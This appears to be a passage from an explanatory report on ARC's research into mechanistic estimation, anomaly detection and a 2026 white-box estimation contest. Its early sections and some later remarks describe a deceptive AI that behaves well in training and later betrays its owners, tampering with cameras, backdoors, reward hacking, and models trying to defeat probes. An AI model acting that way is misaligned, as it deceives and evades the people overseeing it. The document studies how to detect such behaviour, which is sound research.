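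A broader definition of the usual reason would reduce false alarms but might miss a deceptive model. Such a model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and later betrays its owners for the same reason, so in that sense it always acts for its usual reason. ARC hopes to draw a finer distinction, based on what makes the answers vary, but Matolcsi never understood why any such distinction should flag the betrayal without also flagging the drill.

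ARC also has a plan for detecting tampering by considering what would happen if half of an AI's actions were removed. If the AI is honest, the diamond may be stolen, and every camera will then show an empty vault. If the AI tampers, one camera may show the diamond while another doesn't. A model that can predict the results of partial plans could therefore reveal tampering through contradictions between the cameras.

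Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and that rougher versions are well worth trying, such as adding noise to an AI's activations and watching for contradictions. He is mainly unsure how it connects with heuristic explanations. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation rather than physical actions, but he never learned how this would work. For example, an honest plan succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea what the predicted images would show if someone deleted that fact from the explanation.

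The plan can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If the robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends them all, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras exposed, and the pictures contradict each other. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

To avoid arguments about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation, in which a trusted slow model can do the same tasks as a faster model that might be deceptive. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, and the detector has to find these cases without running the slow model. This definition makes the goal precise, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes the goal easier to reach. A program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, and a strong neural network will often choose the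 same moves. Explaining why they agree seems to require matching the network's activations to steps in that enormous search, which he can't imagine doing.

ARC's original proposal also included tests that would need neither a vault nor a superhuman AI, and a detector that failed them would be unlikely to catch a deceptive AI. In one, an attacker trains a hidden trigger, or backdoor, into a network. The defender gets clean inputs and has to recognise when the trigger causes the network's output on a new input. In another, a character in a story gives a wrong answer, and the task is to tell whether the language model lacks the right answer or is predicting that the character wouldn't know it.

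### An idea on the back burner

Hilton replied to Matolcsi that the objections he took most seriously were the false alarms, the estimates lost in the noise, and empirical regularities, which are facts learned from data that nothing inside the network explains further. He said that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all of them. Hilton's own case for the research doesn't depend on either use. If ARC can develop heuristic arguments that apply convincingly to neural networks, he expects them to be useful for something, just as a complete human-readable account would be. On this view, the two uses illustrate what explanations might be good for, and ARC may revise them.

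This is a reason to continue without an answer to the objections, but Matolcsi pointed out a gap in it. He doubted that ARC could build such a framework without dealing with empirical regularities. Hilton thought it over and agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them. He and his colleagues found one possible exception, though not an especially compelling one, in low probability estimation where the input distribution and the catastrophe are both formally defined, much like the rare-token experiment.

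By 2026, ARC's plan, as Winer describes it, centred on estimating the probability of catastrophe and training the model to lower it. He lists anomaly detection as optional. He thinks it would cure both deception and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted, if it worked. But he writes that nobody has turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner".

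In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that ARC still hopes to answer questions that are "intractable for sampling". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also still believes that developers could use the causes of a model's behaviour, as well as its outputs, to decide what to reward in training. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

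## Random half-spaces and the goal of matching sampling

In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, checking each condition separately reduces the number of runs needed from about 10¹⁸ to about three million. With 100 million runs per condition, a tester could measure each probability to within about 10%, and their product, 10⁻¹⁸, to within about 17%.

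To make this saving, someone must first discover that the catastrophe-recognising program checks for exactly these conditions. The tester still measures each condition by sampling, and ARC hopes to do better by also understanding the conditions' structure.

In 2025, ARC adopted this kind of saving as its standard, replacing surprise accounting's practice of scoring explanations in bits. An estimator given about as much computation as a sampler must have a squared error no larger than the sampler's. The purpose of a better estimate is obvious, but Hilton says in *Low probability estimation* that ARC, despite some progress with bits of surprise, always found it confusing to say why an explanation needed to meet that requirement.

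Squared error also avoids the reference class problem. The 23 bits for Hilton's circuit depended on which other circuits might have occurred, whereas anyone can check an estimate of a network's average output by running the network enough times. But nobody can run a network enough times to check an estimate for an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸.

### The matching sampling principle

The new standard rests on the matching sampling principle. Write M for a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and θ for its weights. The network takes a random input x and a second input c, called the context. ARC conjectures that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is advice π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

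- G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];
- G is mechanistic.

The left side of the inequality is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the expected squared error of a sampler that runs the network 1/ε² times. If ε is 0.01, the sampler runs the network 10,000 times, and for a network that is right on 95% of inputs in every context, the inequality allows a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

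The order of the conditions means that one estimator has to work for every network with the same architecture, and one piece of advice has to work for every context and every tolerance. ARC limits the length of the advice partly because it wants to learn the advice alongside the weights, and partly because it thinks an object with far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

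ARC's first attempt at the principle had no context, which left a loophole. The advice could be "the average is 0.42", and an estimator that copied this number would be fast and exact without explaining anything. In the final version, the advice is fixed before the context is chosen at random, so the advice has to help the estimator with many different contexts. For example, the context might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half.

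*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that, when there are enough contexts, the length limit prevents the advice from being a table with the answer for every context. A 50-bit context has about 10¹⁵ possible values, roughly a thousand times the number of weights in a trillion-parameter network.

The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, but not for every one. A context could be a program that the network runs on x, so an estimator that was accurate for every context would have to predict the output of any program without advice about that program. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano says that a very specific question may need its own advice, with about as many bits as it takes to specify the question.

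### Why ARC expects to match sampling

ARC illustrates its reasoning with a logic circuit that takes 100 bits as input. A simple heuristic argument predicts that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 50%, but the true figure is 49%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance if all the bits affect the output. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs, but a mechanistic estimate can account for it only by identifying a reason for it.

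One possible reason is that different gates use the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. If the advice includes this, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Only 1,024 cases then matter, few enough that 49% could easily be chance. The advice would list the 10 bits but not the 49%, which has no further explanation, and the estimator would compute that figure by running all 1,024 cases.

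If the estimator can check only 512 cases in the time available, it checks them and assumes half of the others give 1. On average over circuits of this kind, its squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for a sampler that makes 512 runs. This factor of four is the estimator's smallest advantage in this example. With 10 runs, its squared error is about a hundred times smaller than the sampler's, and with 1,024 it has no error.

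Knowing the structure therefore helps only modestly at some budgets, which is why the general conjecture is about matching sampling rather than beating it by a wide margin. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on all networks to do much better on trained ones, because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

For rare events, matching sampling is a weak requirement. Suppose only one combination opens a four-digit lock. If we estimate the probability that a random combination opens it as zero, the squared error is 10⁻⁸, and sampling needs about 10,000 tries to do as well. If a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, an estimate of zero is more accurate than sampling with fewer than about 10¹⁸ runs. An estimator could therefore match sampling at every feasible number of samples and still not distinguish a safe network from a dangerous one. To be useful for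 ARC's main purpose, it would have to do far better than the principle requires.

ARC has also stated a version of the principle that removes ε and compares the estimator with a single run. The usual version follows from applying this one to a larger network that runs the original m times on separate inputs and averages the results. Averaging reduces the variance by a factor of m, so matching one run of the larger network means matching m runs of the original. The argument has a small gap, because it needs a single estimator that works for every m.

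Another version treats M as a general-purpose computer and θ as a program that must stop after a million steps. A solution to this version would cover every architecture, because a program only slightly longer than a network's weights can reproduce the network's behavior. ARC also considers random programs where the estimator gets no advice. The estimator would have to approach the right answer for every program as it gets more time, so it would probably have to search for structure itself.

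Hilton says that the strongest forms of this goal that ARC considers require an estimator to outperform any sampling method, including importance sampling. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a "bold conjecture" that mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does, for all problems.

### What "mechanistic" means

In ARC's example, a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling gives an average output of 1, while a mechanistic estimator whose only explanation predicts 0 gives 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 when n is 20. Both methods add up the 100 observed outputs, but sampling divides the total by the 100 inputs checked, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

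If the network always outputs 1, the second answer is almost as wrong as it could be. The matching sampling principle allows no error in this case, however large ε is, because an output that never changes has zero variance. Like the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture therefore implies that such a regularity has a short explanation, which would let the estimator deduce the answer exactly.

The ban on generalising from samples also applies inside the estimator. Winer of ARC gives the example of an estimator that derives a complicated object from the weights, tests it on 100 samples and assumes that their average is typical. This estimator isn't mechanistic, even though it deduced the object from the weights. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it doesn't assume that the others resemble them.

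Winer also associates the word with breaking a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but a group of neurons could be, so studying them one at a time isn't enough. The pieces should be both simple and independent. Many of ARC's estimates are sums of terms that ARC has no reason to think are correlated.

Winer makes an exception for data about the outside world. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC is willing to learn this from samples. Training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, but the outside world hasn't been optimised in this way. Deliberately poisoned data would be a problem for this argument.

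Even here, deduction can help. Suppose x is normally distributed with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and someone wants to estimate the average of x². They could average the squared samples, or they could estimate the mean from the samples and calculate the average of x² from it. If the true mean is 1, the second method has about a third less squared error for the same number of samples.

The general conjecture requires algorithms to be "mechanistic", but ARC has no formal definition of the word. Without that requirement, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle, since it takes the permitted time and has the permitted expected error. Banning random numbers would not be enough, because an algorithm could use a fixed list of inputs that works as well as a random sample. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the general conjecture, because people could disagree about whether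 a particular algorithm counts as mechanistic.

The lack of a definition matters less for individual problems. If an algorithm clearly doesn't generalise from samples, anyone can compare its errors with those of a sampler. A failure to find such an algorithm is harder to interpret, since one might exist under a different definition.

### Where random half-spaces intersect

The first problem that ARC solved under the new standard is geometric. A vector v defines a half-space, the set of points x for which the dot product v·x is at least 0. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random direction x lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that all k neurons are active in a one-layer network with random weights. The vectors are the context, and there are no trained weights, so the estimator needs no advice.

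If the k half-spaces were independent, a random direction would lie in all of them with probability 1/2ᵏ. But two vectors 60 degrees apart define half-spaces that overlap in a third of all directions instead of a quarter. With many vectors, the small departures from independence combine in complicated ways.

Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x is in half-space number t and 0 if it isn't. The product of all k of these functions is 1 exactly where the half-spaces intersect. ARC's algorithm keeps a simplified version of this product:

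1. Start with the constant 1.
2. Multiply by h₁, then replace the result with the polynomial of degree d or less that is closest to it in average squared error.
3. Do the same with h₂, h₃ and so on.
4. Calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

For two half-spaces, degree 1 and normally distributed x, it is possible to follow the calculation by hand. The closest polynomial to h₁ is 1/2 + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying by h₂ and averaging gives

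1/4 + 0.159(v₁·v₂),

where both vectors have length 1. At 60 degrees, v₁·v₂ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.330, close to the true value of 0.333. The estimator has deduced from the angle how much the two half-spaces overlap, without testing any directions.

ARC sets the polynomial's degree to the largest d for which nᵈ is no more than 1/ε², so in 100 dimensions a budget of 10,000 samples allows degree 2. The difficult part is finding the closest polynomial fast enough. Linear regression, the obvious method, uses a matrix with 1/ε² rows and 1/ε² columns, or 100 million entries in this case. ARC found a faster method by building the approximation from Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when the inputs are normally distributed.

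Hilton reports a proof that the algorithm's error falls at least as fast as a sampler's. In tests, it fell slightly faster. The tests counted each term of the polynomial as one sample, although a term takes more computation. They therefore support the claim about the rate of improvement but don't show which method is more accurate for a given amount of computation.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from May 2026, extends the method to other problems in which the output is a product of random factors:

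M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x).

For half-spaces, each factor checks whether x is in one of the half-spaces. For random #3-SAT, each factor checks whether x satisfies a random clause such as "x₁ OR NOT x₅ OR x₉", and the average is the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause.

The algorithm alternates between multiplying in a factor and simplifying the result, much as Wu's estimator for the maximum-finding network repeatedly reduced 100 values to ten averages. The remaining factors are random, but ARC knows their distribution, so it can calculate in advance which features of the current product they are likely to interact with most strongly. The algorithm keeps these features, which are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and drops the rest. The largest eigenvalue it leaves out limits the error.

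The method also covers permanents. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all products formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column. In 2025, ARC listed permanents of grids of random +1s and −1s among the problems it had solved. The 2026 post calls that case trivial because the products are uncorrelated. For a 20-by-20 grid, estimating the average product as zero beats sampling fewer than about 2 × 10¹⁸ choices.

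Grids of 0s and 1s are harder, and ARC's methods for them still do worse than sampling. Its methods for half-spaces and #3-SAT roughly match or outperform sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors, but they rely on the problems being symmetric. An alternative method for #3-SAT allows some of the coefficients that describe the clauses to have any size, as long as their signs are random.

ARC believes it has a solution to the half-space problem, apart from some details, when the vectors tend to point along one particular direction. It has no general solution for vectors from an arbitrary normal distribution or for vectors that a learning algorithm has chosen. It also has a method for wide random networks, called cumulant propagation, but expects random recurrent networks to be much harder because they use the same weights at every step, which gives complicated structure more chance to arise.

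ARC regards these random problems as the base case for its study of trained networks. They test whether an estimator can handle unstructured detail, but not whether anyone can find and describe structure, because the problems have none.

### Building the advice during training

The main version of the principle guarantees only that good advice exists, so ARC also proposes a "train and explain" version, which requires an algorithm that finds the advice. Training starts from a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Under this conjecture, every training algorithm T that turns seeds into weights has a matching algorithm E that turns the same seeds into advice. E may take at most a fixed multiple of T's running time.

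The bound now applies to the error averaged over seeds as well as contexts, so an estimator could meet it and still be badly wrong about an occasional training run. The main version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computation, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice.

E is given access to training because indistinguishability obfuscation could hide the structure of a finished network. If a training algorithm wrote a readable program and then obfuscated it into the weights, nobody could feasibly recover the structure from the weights, but E would have access to the program before it was obfuscated. A hidden backdoor poses the same difficulty, and Hilton says an estimator may need advice that points out the backdoor.

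This worst-case argument shows that no efficient method can recover the structure of every possible network from its weights alone, but ordinary training may not hide structure so thoroughly. Winer of ARC nevertheless thinks that watching training is necessary for probes that remain reliable when a model is trying to defeat them. The hope is that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice will record it too. If a harmful plan relies on chemistry that people don't know, the estimated probability of catastrophe would then still reflect that chemistry. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest.

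The explanation can be hard to find even with access to training. Christiano hopes that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, since mathematicians have discovered and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. If so, a search like the one that trains networks might also find their explanations. He puts the chance that this is true at "less than 50-50".

The estimator also has to rely on advice it may not be able to verify. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. E can record that T selected the network for this reason, but may have no short proof that the average is high. ARC accepts unverified advice because requiring verification would multiply the estimator's permitted running time by the size of θ, which is a trillion for a trillion-parameter network, and ARC doesn't expect that to be practical.

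The advice could be a compressed description of the network. ARC would first need an estimator that works without advice on any program that can't be replaced by a much shorter equivalent. For other programs, the advice would be the shorter equivalent, and the estimator would check that it reproduces the original before analysing it. ARC doesn't know whether an explaining algorithm could find such a description during training.

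The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely specify AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. One difficulty is that recreating the network from this short description means repeating all of its training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

### A trained second layer

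In 2025, ARC began work on a problem that does need advice. The network has a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights from the inputs to the hidden layer are random, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights, which connect the hidden layer to the output. The task is to estimate the average output on normally distributed inputs at least as accurately as sampling, for any second-layer weights. A second task is to produce the advice from the training record, in time proportional to the record's length.

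ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here. The method relies on dependence among large groups of variables being negligible, and worst-case second-layer weights could make that dependence important.

ARC instead approximates the total that reaches the output neuron as a polynomial in the inputs. For each degree d, it stores the coefficients in an array called a tensor, labeled with the Hebrew letter ש (shin). It wants to use these tensors to calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the total, which would give the average output. With Hermite polynomials, the mean is the constant coefficient, and the variance is a weighted sum of the squares of the other coefficients. In general, each cumulant is an infinite sum of terms formed by multiplying copies of the tensors in different patterns.

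The advice supplies the tensors. With 100 inputs, the degree-2 tensor has 10,000 entries and the degree-3 tensor has a million. ARC says all the necessary tensors will fit in the advice if the number of samples to match is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. It also believes an explaining algorithm can learn the tensors alongside the weights.

The method for approximating the infinite sum is unfinished. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was looking for ways to recognise negligible terms early and skip them. ARC expected the finished algorithm to be complicated, so it might be slower than sampling in practice even if it matched sampling in theory. It might also do better than the theory guarantees, because typical weights are easier to handle than the worst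 case.

In November 2025, ARC described this as substantial progress, but no later post listed on its blog is devoted to the problem. Even a full solution would cover only a limited form of learning, because the first layer stays random and training never changes what the hidden neurons respond to, only how the network combines their outputs.

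## Wide random networks and the public estimation contest

The half-space problem concerns a single-layer network. For networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulant propagation, the method from its 2022 paper that failed to respect proofs. The method starts from a description of the input distribution and works out, layer by layer, how the values inside the network are distributed, instead of running the network on many inputs.

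Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. A layer's first-order cumulants are the means of its neurons, and its second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how pairs vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way dependence, and higher-order ones measure dependence among larger groups. In a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

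### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x) and another computes b = ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is 2, then a is 2 and b is 0. A third neuron computes ReLU(a − b), and the task is to estimate its average output.

Both a and b have mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and variance about 0.341. Their difference has mean 0, and if a and b were independent, its variance would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Cumulant propagation treats a − b as approximately normal. The ReLU of a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), so the estimate is about 0.329.

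But a and b aren't independent. One of them is always zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399², or −0.159. This raises the variance of a − b to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate to 0.399, which is exact because a − b equals x.

Now suppose the third neuron computes ReLU(a + b) instead. The sum a + b is the absolute value of x, which is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true average is its mean, 0.798. Its variance is 0.363. A normal distribution with this mean and variance falls below zero about 9% of the time. Replacing those negative values with zero raises the estimated average to 0.824.

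The mean and covariance alone can't correct this error. The third cumulant of a + b is about 0.218, which reflects a distribution with a long right tail and no left tail. Including it lowers the estimate to 0.802. The next group of terms, which includes the fourth cumulant, lowers it to 0.799.

### The result for wide networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer sends its output to every neuron in the next. Each network has n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons. The inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed. The weights have variance 2/n, a common choice for initializing a network before training.

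The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. Much of the theory of wide networks does the reverse, fixing the input and averaging over random weights. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some chosen order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error of its own.
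3. At each ReLU, treat the sums as normal, with corrections for the higher cumulants, and calculate the cumulants of the results up to order K. This step is approximate.
4. At the output, return the means.

With K = 2, the algorithm approximates the covariance of two neurons after a ReLU by the first term of a series. For the neurons that received x and −x, this term gives −0.25, while the true covariance is −0.159. In a wide random network, however, the correlation between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n. At width 256 that is 1/16, so the first term is off by only about 2%.

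A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore calculates variances without this shortcut. When Wu and colleagues removed both this refinement and an extra number the algorithm tracks when K is odd, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

The theorem fixes the number of layers and lets the width n grow. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The basic algorithm needs about the same. A version that stores the cumulants in a compressed form needs about n/ε², which is n times faster, provided ε² is at most about 1/n². Both results also require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

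The theorem bounds the error averaged over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. The bound also holds only up to constant factors, and the proof covers only polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to it.

They tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the compressed versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

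The method becomes less accurate with depth because each layer's approximation error affects every later layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the depth and n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight, and doubling the width would divide it by eight. Their measurements roughly fit this pattern. The relative error of sampling, by contrast, depends only on the number of samples. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

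Wu and colleagues believe that a sampling-free algorithm could avoid this growth in error, but they don't have one. Operation counts also don't fully determine running time. ARC notes that its algorithms often run more slowly than sampling because it has made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

The advantage was greater for rare events. One test was to estimate the probability that a neuron's input exceeded 3 in a network of width 256 with four hidden layers. Sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Using a similar amount of computation, the third-order algorithm had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller. It beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

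### The estimation contest

To encourage better methods, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. A white-box method uses a network's weights, while a black-box method only observes its outputs. Contestants could use either or both. ARC strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid black-box sampling entirely.

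Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and returned the average output of every neuron. Only the final layer counted towards the ranking. The score was

squared error × (share of the computing budget used, or 0.1 if that is larger),

averaged over the test networks, so lower was better. If a program exceeded the budget, the grader replaced its answers for that network with zeros. The reference answers came from sampling with roughly 15,000 times the contestants' budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

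| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network (FLOPs) | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The budget in every round allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. First prize for the best score was $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. Separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 were offered for the best algorithmic idea. For these, the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favoured mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody can understand.

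Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a contestant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The scores below come from public test networks and contestants' own reports in August and September. The prizes depend instead on a private run with new networks.

Two contestants, writing under the usernames jamesrahenry and 504aldo, give the fullest accounts of the methods. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compares the published Phase 1 entries, and *Everything we tried* (504aldo) describes a Phase 2 entry in detail. The table adds a plain-sampling score for Phase 1 from skye_nygaard (2026) and a hybrid entry for Phase 2 from *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026). Scores are in billionths, and only those in the same column are comparable.

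| Method | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 647 | about 1,200 |
| Sampling with evenly spread inputs | 97 | – |
| Hybrid of sampling and analysis | 91 | 304 |
| Sampling-free | 1,653 | 5.4 |

### Phase 1: sampling does better in deep networks

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Several of the strongest documented entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set that covers the possible directions more evenly, an approach called quasi-Monte Carlo. The set contains 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus their opposites, for 66,048 in all. Any two directions from different groups are almost perpendicular, always off by the same angle. The expected error is about a third lower than with the same number of random directions in opposite pairs.

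The contestant kaileh57 proved that, in an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of inputs of the same size with positive weights can reduce the relevant measure of error by more than about 0.02%. Further progress would have to come from runs that use less compute, choosing inputs for the particular network, or combining the set with analysis.

Team Puffi's hybrid, one of the best documented entries, took the last route. It ran the network on the same kind of evenly spread inputs and also estimated the averages at an early layer analytically. The difference between the two sets of averages at that layer shows how unrepresentative the sampled inputs are, and the program used it to correct the sampled averages at the final layer. According to jamesrahenry, the correction reduced the error by about 18% overall and helped on 34 of 50 networks. *A variance/bias budget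 for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes another hybrid, which sampled through the first 31 layers and handled the last one analytically.

Hybrids also have a limit, because well-chosen inputs may already remove the error that a correction would remove. In one contestant's test, a simple correction improved the result by a factor of 1.42 with random inputs but only 1.04 with evenly spread ones.

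Sampling-free methods did worse than even plain sampling. Team Puffi's sampling-free entry had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method on a matched set of networks. It also beat the fourth-order method with about 1/200 of the compute by approximating the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns. Its error was still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling.

Simple corrections didn't close this gap. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* reports that multiplying a sampling-free estimate by one constant reduced its squared error about threefold. Any remaining predictable pattern in the errors faded exponentially with depth and was undetectable at the final layer. Another contestant found that a program given the true means and covariances at every layer would score about 55, which would have placed only about fifth at the time. An estimator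 that tracks only means and covariances therefore couldn't have won, however accurately it tracked them.

Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, instead trained part of the estimator to correct for the cumulants it left out. Such an entry never runs the network whose activations it estimates, but its corrections are learned from other networks, so it is less clearly mechanistic than a calculation deduced from the weights alone.

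The published entries may not be representative of all the submissions. The first version of the census, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had beaten their own, and that nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. Two extremely low public scores, 0.095 and 1.5, disappeared in a final rescoring, and jamesrahenry knew of no published technique that could explain them.

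### Phase 2: analysis does better in wide networks

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive, which lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture of Wu and colleagues holds, this change alone divides the third-order method's relative error by about 500. It does not reduce the relative error of plain sampling.

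On 10 September, the one-person team 504aldo ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard with an entry that used no sampling. Its score was about 200 times better than plain sampling's and about 70 times better than that of the covariance-propagation example the organisers supplied.

ARC's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget. Each ReLU layer adds some third-order dependence, and the algorithm has to track every contribution through all later layers. 504aldo first reduced the algorithm's usage to about half of the budget, partly by removing duplicated work.

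The next version halved the error by approximating part of the fourth-order information. 504aldo found that this part was nearly proportional to the covariance, with one constant for each layer. The constants came from fitting eight public networks. The estimate never samples the network being tested, but it relies on a pattern whose cause 504aldo calls an open question.

Later versions compressed the older contributions and used a faster way to multiply matrices. These changes reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget and barely changed the accuracy.

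The account also lists 25 ideas that failed. Ignoring the contribution of even one earlier layer made the error about four times as large. Tracking these contributions took 95% of the computation, and 504aldo found no way to compress them much further. Combining the method with sampling didn't help either, because a worthwhile hybrid would have had to reduce the variance of sampling at least 33-fold, and the best one reduced it only 1.5-fold.

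The blend in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* gave three quarters of the weight to covariance propagation and one quarter to sampling. It reduced its baseline's error by about 25%, but its score was still more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's.

The leader on 10 September had a score of about 2.7, half of 504aldo's. 504aldo didn't know how the top entries worked but suspected that they represented the cumulants differently. Their scores were more than 400 times better than that of ordinary sampling, so ordinary sampling is unlikely to explain them, but without the leaders' methods it is unclear whether they avoided sampling entirely. The best-documented Phase 2 result supports ARC's prediction for wide, moderately deep networks. In Phase 1, the prediction failed for the methods that contestants found, though a better sampling-free method may exist.

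### How much of the work AI models did

ARC encouraged contestants to use AI models, partly to see whether the models could make progress on a problem with a clear numerical score. The models did most of the technical work in several entries. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator and experiment scripts, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. Pepper's write-up lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author.

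In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) reports more extensive use of AI. Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the document, while Henry, the contestant who also compiled the census, directed the research and reviewed the results. These disclosures don't show how much AI contributed to the contest as a whole, because most entries have no write-up. 504aldo labels some of Claude's explanations as unvalidated, so a program may earn a good score before anyone knows why it works.

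A method can score low without being mechanistic, as the one using evenly spread inputs did in Phase 1. ARC had hoped for a formal test to make up for the lack of a definition of "mechanistic". The squared error of random sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose errors shrink fast enough for the corresponding sum to be finite. Researchers, or AI models, could then have searched for estimators with this property.

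The conjecture held for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general version. They verified the counterexample in Lean. Quasi-Monte Carlo often has the property too, so the conjecture would not have distinguished mechanistic estimators from other estimators even if it were true.

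ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now consider this a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. They regard the counterexample as only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle.

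### Whether random networks are the right test

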